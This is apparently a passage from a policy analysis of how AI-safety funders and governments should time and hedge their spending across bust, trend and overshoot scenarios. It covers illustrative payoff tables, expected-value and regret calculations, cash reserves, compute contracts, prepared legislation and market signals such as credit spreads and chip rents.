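| Project | Bust | Trend | Overshoot | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast evaluation tools | 3 | 7 | 10 | 7 |
| Training new researchers | 8 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| A draft law held ready for a crisis | 10 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

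The tools matter most when new models arrive quickly, and the researchers matter most when AI progress is slow. The law does little until there is a crisis, which could be a crash or a serious accident during an overshoot.

If the probabilities are 25% for a bust, 50% for the trend and 25% for an overshoot, the expected value of the tools is

0.25 × 3 + 0.5 × 7 + 0.25 × 10 = 6.75

The next table raises the probability of a bust and keeps the trend twice as likely as an overshoot.

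| Probability of a bust | Tools | Researchers | Draft law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.75 | 5.5 | 4.75 |
| 40% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 5.8 |
| 55% | 5.25 | 6.5 | 6.85 |

The ranking reverses completely as the probability of a bust rises from 25% to 55%. These results are sensitive to the invented values. If the tools were worth 5 in a bust instead of 3, they would stay ahead until the probability reached 50%.

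Regret is the difference between a project's value and that of the best project in the same scenario. Training researchers has the largest possible regret, 8, because in an overshoot it achieves 2 when the tools would have achieved 10. The law's largest regret is 5, so a policymaker who could not defend any probabilities for the scenarios might choose it. But comparing the largest regrets gives an unlikely scenario as much weight as a likely one, which makes little sense for ordinary grants.

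Cost can matter more than either calculation. Drafting a law usually costs less than training researchers, because it takes a few lawyers rather than years of salaries. If the law costs a tenth as much as the tools, and 90% of the tools' budget buys 90% of their value, the foundation can pay for the whole law and most of the tools. The combined value is then 12.7 in a bust, 8.3 on trend and 14 in an overshoot, which is more than any single project achieves in each scenario.

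### What to do now and what to leave for later

A foundation could also wait until it knows more. If it knew what would happen, it would choose the law in a bust and the tools otherwise, which raises the expected value from 6.75 to 8.5. Waiting for perfect information would therefore be worthwhile if the delay reduced the projects' value by less than about 21%.

Real warnings are less reliable. Suppose a warning appears before 70% of busts and in 20% of cases when no bust follows. After a warning, the probability of a bust rises from 25% to 54%, and the foundation should choose the law. Without a warning, the probability falls to 11%, and it should choose the tools. The expected value is about 7.2, so waiting is worthwhile only if the delay reduces that value by less than about 7%. For projects that take years to produce results, a delay of a few months could easily reduce it by more than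 that.

Incident reporting, registers of large chip clusters and better capability tests are worth starting now, because they help in every scenario.

Other actions cost too much, or could do harm, if a funder or government takes them too early:

| Action | Signal to wait for | Risk of acting early |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a failed neocloud's cluster | Lenders selling whole sites | Paying the price of a shortage |
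| Hiring many engineers from AI companies | Layoffs at developers | Paying salaries set during a boom |
| Signing a long compute contract | Multi-year rents that have stopped falling | Being tied to an old price |
| Raising a training-compute threshold | A year of data on the largest runs | Covering no new models after a bust |
| Moving money from evaluation to long-term research | Slower growth in models' measured abilities | Leaving models already in development untested |

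### What flexibility costs

Holding money in reserve is the simplest way to keep options open, but that money isn't funding research in the meantime. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, concluded that funders should together spend at least 5% of their capital on AI risk each year, and up to 35% in some cases. They estimated that funders were then spending at most 3%. In the model in *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best annual rate never exceeds 5%, even if AGI is close, though the model's author doubts it is correct. At 35% a year with no investment returns, a $100 million fund would shrink to about $27 million in three years, leaving little for a later crisis.

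A modest reserve outside AI shares limits a funder's losses if those shares fall. Suppose a foundation has $100 million in AI shares and gives away $20 million a year. If the shares halve, it can pay for two and a half years of grants. If it had first moved one year's budget into short-term government bonds, it would have $60 million, enough for three years. If the shares doubled instead, it would have $180 million with the reserve and $200 million without it. That is a reasonable price, since an extra half-year of salaries in a crash is worth more to grantees than a tenth year of grants in a boom.

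Cancellable compute contracts are not always a good deal. Suppose a research group needs 1,000 chips for three years. A fixed contract costs $2.50 per chip-hour, and one that the group can cancel after a year costs $3.

| Contract (illustrative) | Rents stay high | Rents fall to $1 after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed for three years | $65.7 million | $65.7 million |
| Cancellable after one year | $78.8 million | $43.8 million |

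The cancellable contract is cheaper on average only if the chance of such a fall in rents exceeds 37.5%. A group with uncertain funding might still prefer it at 25%, because a bust that lowered rents could also end its grants and leave it unable to pay for a fixed contract.

Prepared legislation costs little to keep ready, but it goes out of date. Its drafters need to update the definitions and thresholds every year or so and keep a few legislators in both parties familiar with the text. They should also write separate versions for a financial crash and for an AI accident, because each would give lawmakers a different reason to act. For instance, a bill on model weights in bankruptcy would be easier to pass after a developer failed than after an AI agent attacked a hospital.

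### Which signals to watch

Credit spreads (the extra interest lenders demand from risky borrowers) and multi-year chip rents usually move first, because traders can change these prices within days.

| Signal | What it measures | Timing | How it has misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit spreads | Lenders' fear of default | Leads | Can widen when chips are still fully rented |
| Multi-year chip rents | Expected scarcity of compute | Leads | An export rule added to the fall in November 2026 |
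| Chip orders | Compute that companies plan to install | Leads installed compute, lags financing | Delivered chips can sit in storage without power |
| Capex guidance | Planned spending in dollars | Lags orders, leads installed compute | Too low since 2024, and inflated by component prices |
| Largest training runs | Compute that developers actually used | Lags orders by one to three years | Developers keep some runs secret or shift compute to inference |
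| Efficiency estimates | Compute needed for a fixed capability | Lags model releases | Published rates range from 3 to 60 times a year |

Spreads and rents together help identify the cause of a slowdown. Wider spreads with steady rents suggest lenders are withdrawing, while falling rents with narrow spreads suggest new supply. When both worsen, demand may be failing.

Rents fell and spreads widened in November 2026, though the export rule caused part of the fall in rents. A cautious funder could decide in advance to move some money only if rents fall for three months in one consistent data series while spreads also widen. By early December, rents had been falling for two months at most, so this condition had not been met. Capex guidance would be a poor substitute because it could keep rising while companies work through old orders.

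### Scenarios that follow one another

The decision example assumes that only one of the three scenarios will happen, but an overshoot can turn into a bust. If half of overshoots do, and a project then has its value counted in both scenarios, the expected value of the tools rises to about 7.1 and that of training researchers to 6.5. This halves the gap between them. The best plan may then be to build the tools first while starting to train researchers, who would finish during the downturn.

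A large funder or government can also change the probabilities it is trying to estimate. If a major foundation sold its AI shares quickly, other investors might follow. If a government promised to buy failed data centres, lenders might finance more of them. Announcing which signals will trigger a policy can make those signals less reliable. A neocloud that knew regulators were watching rents could offer customers free months instead of lower prices, which would lower the real rent without changing the published one.
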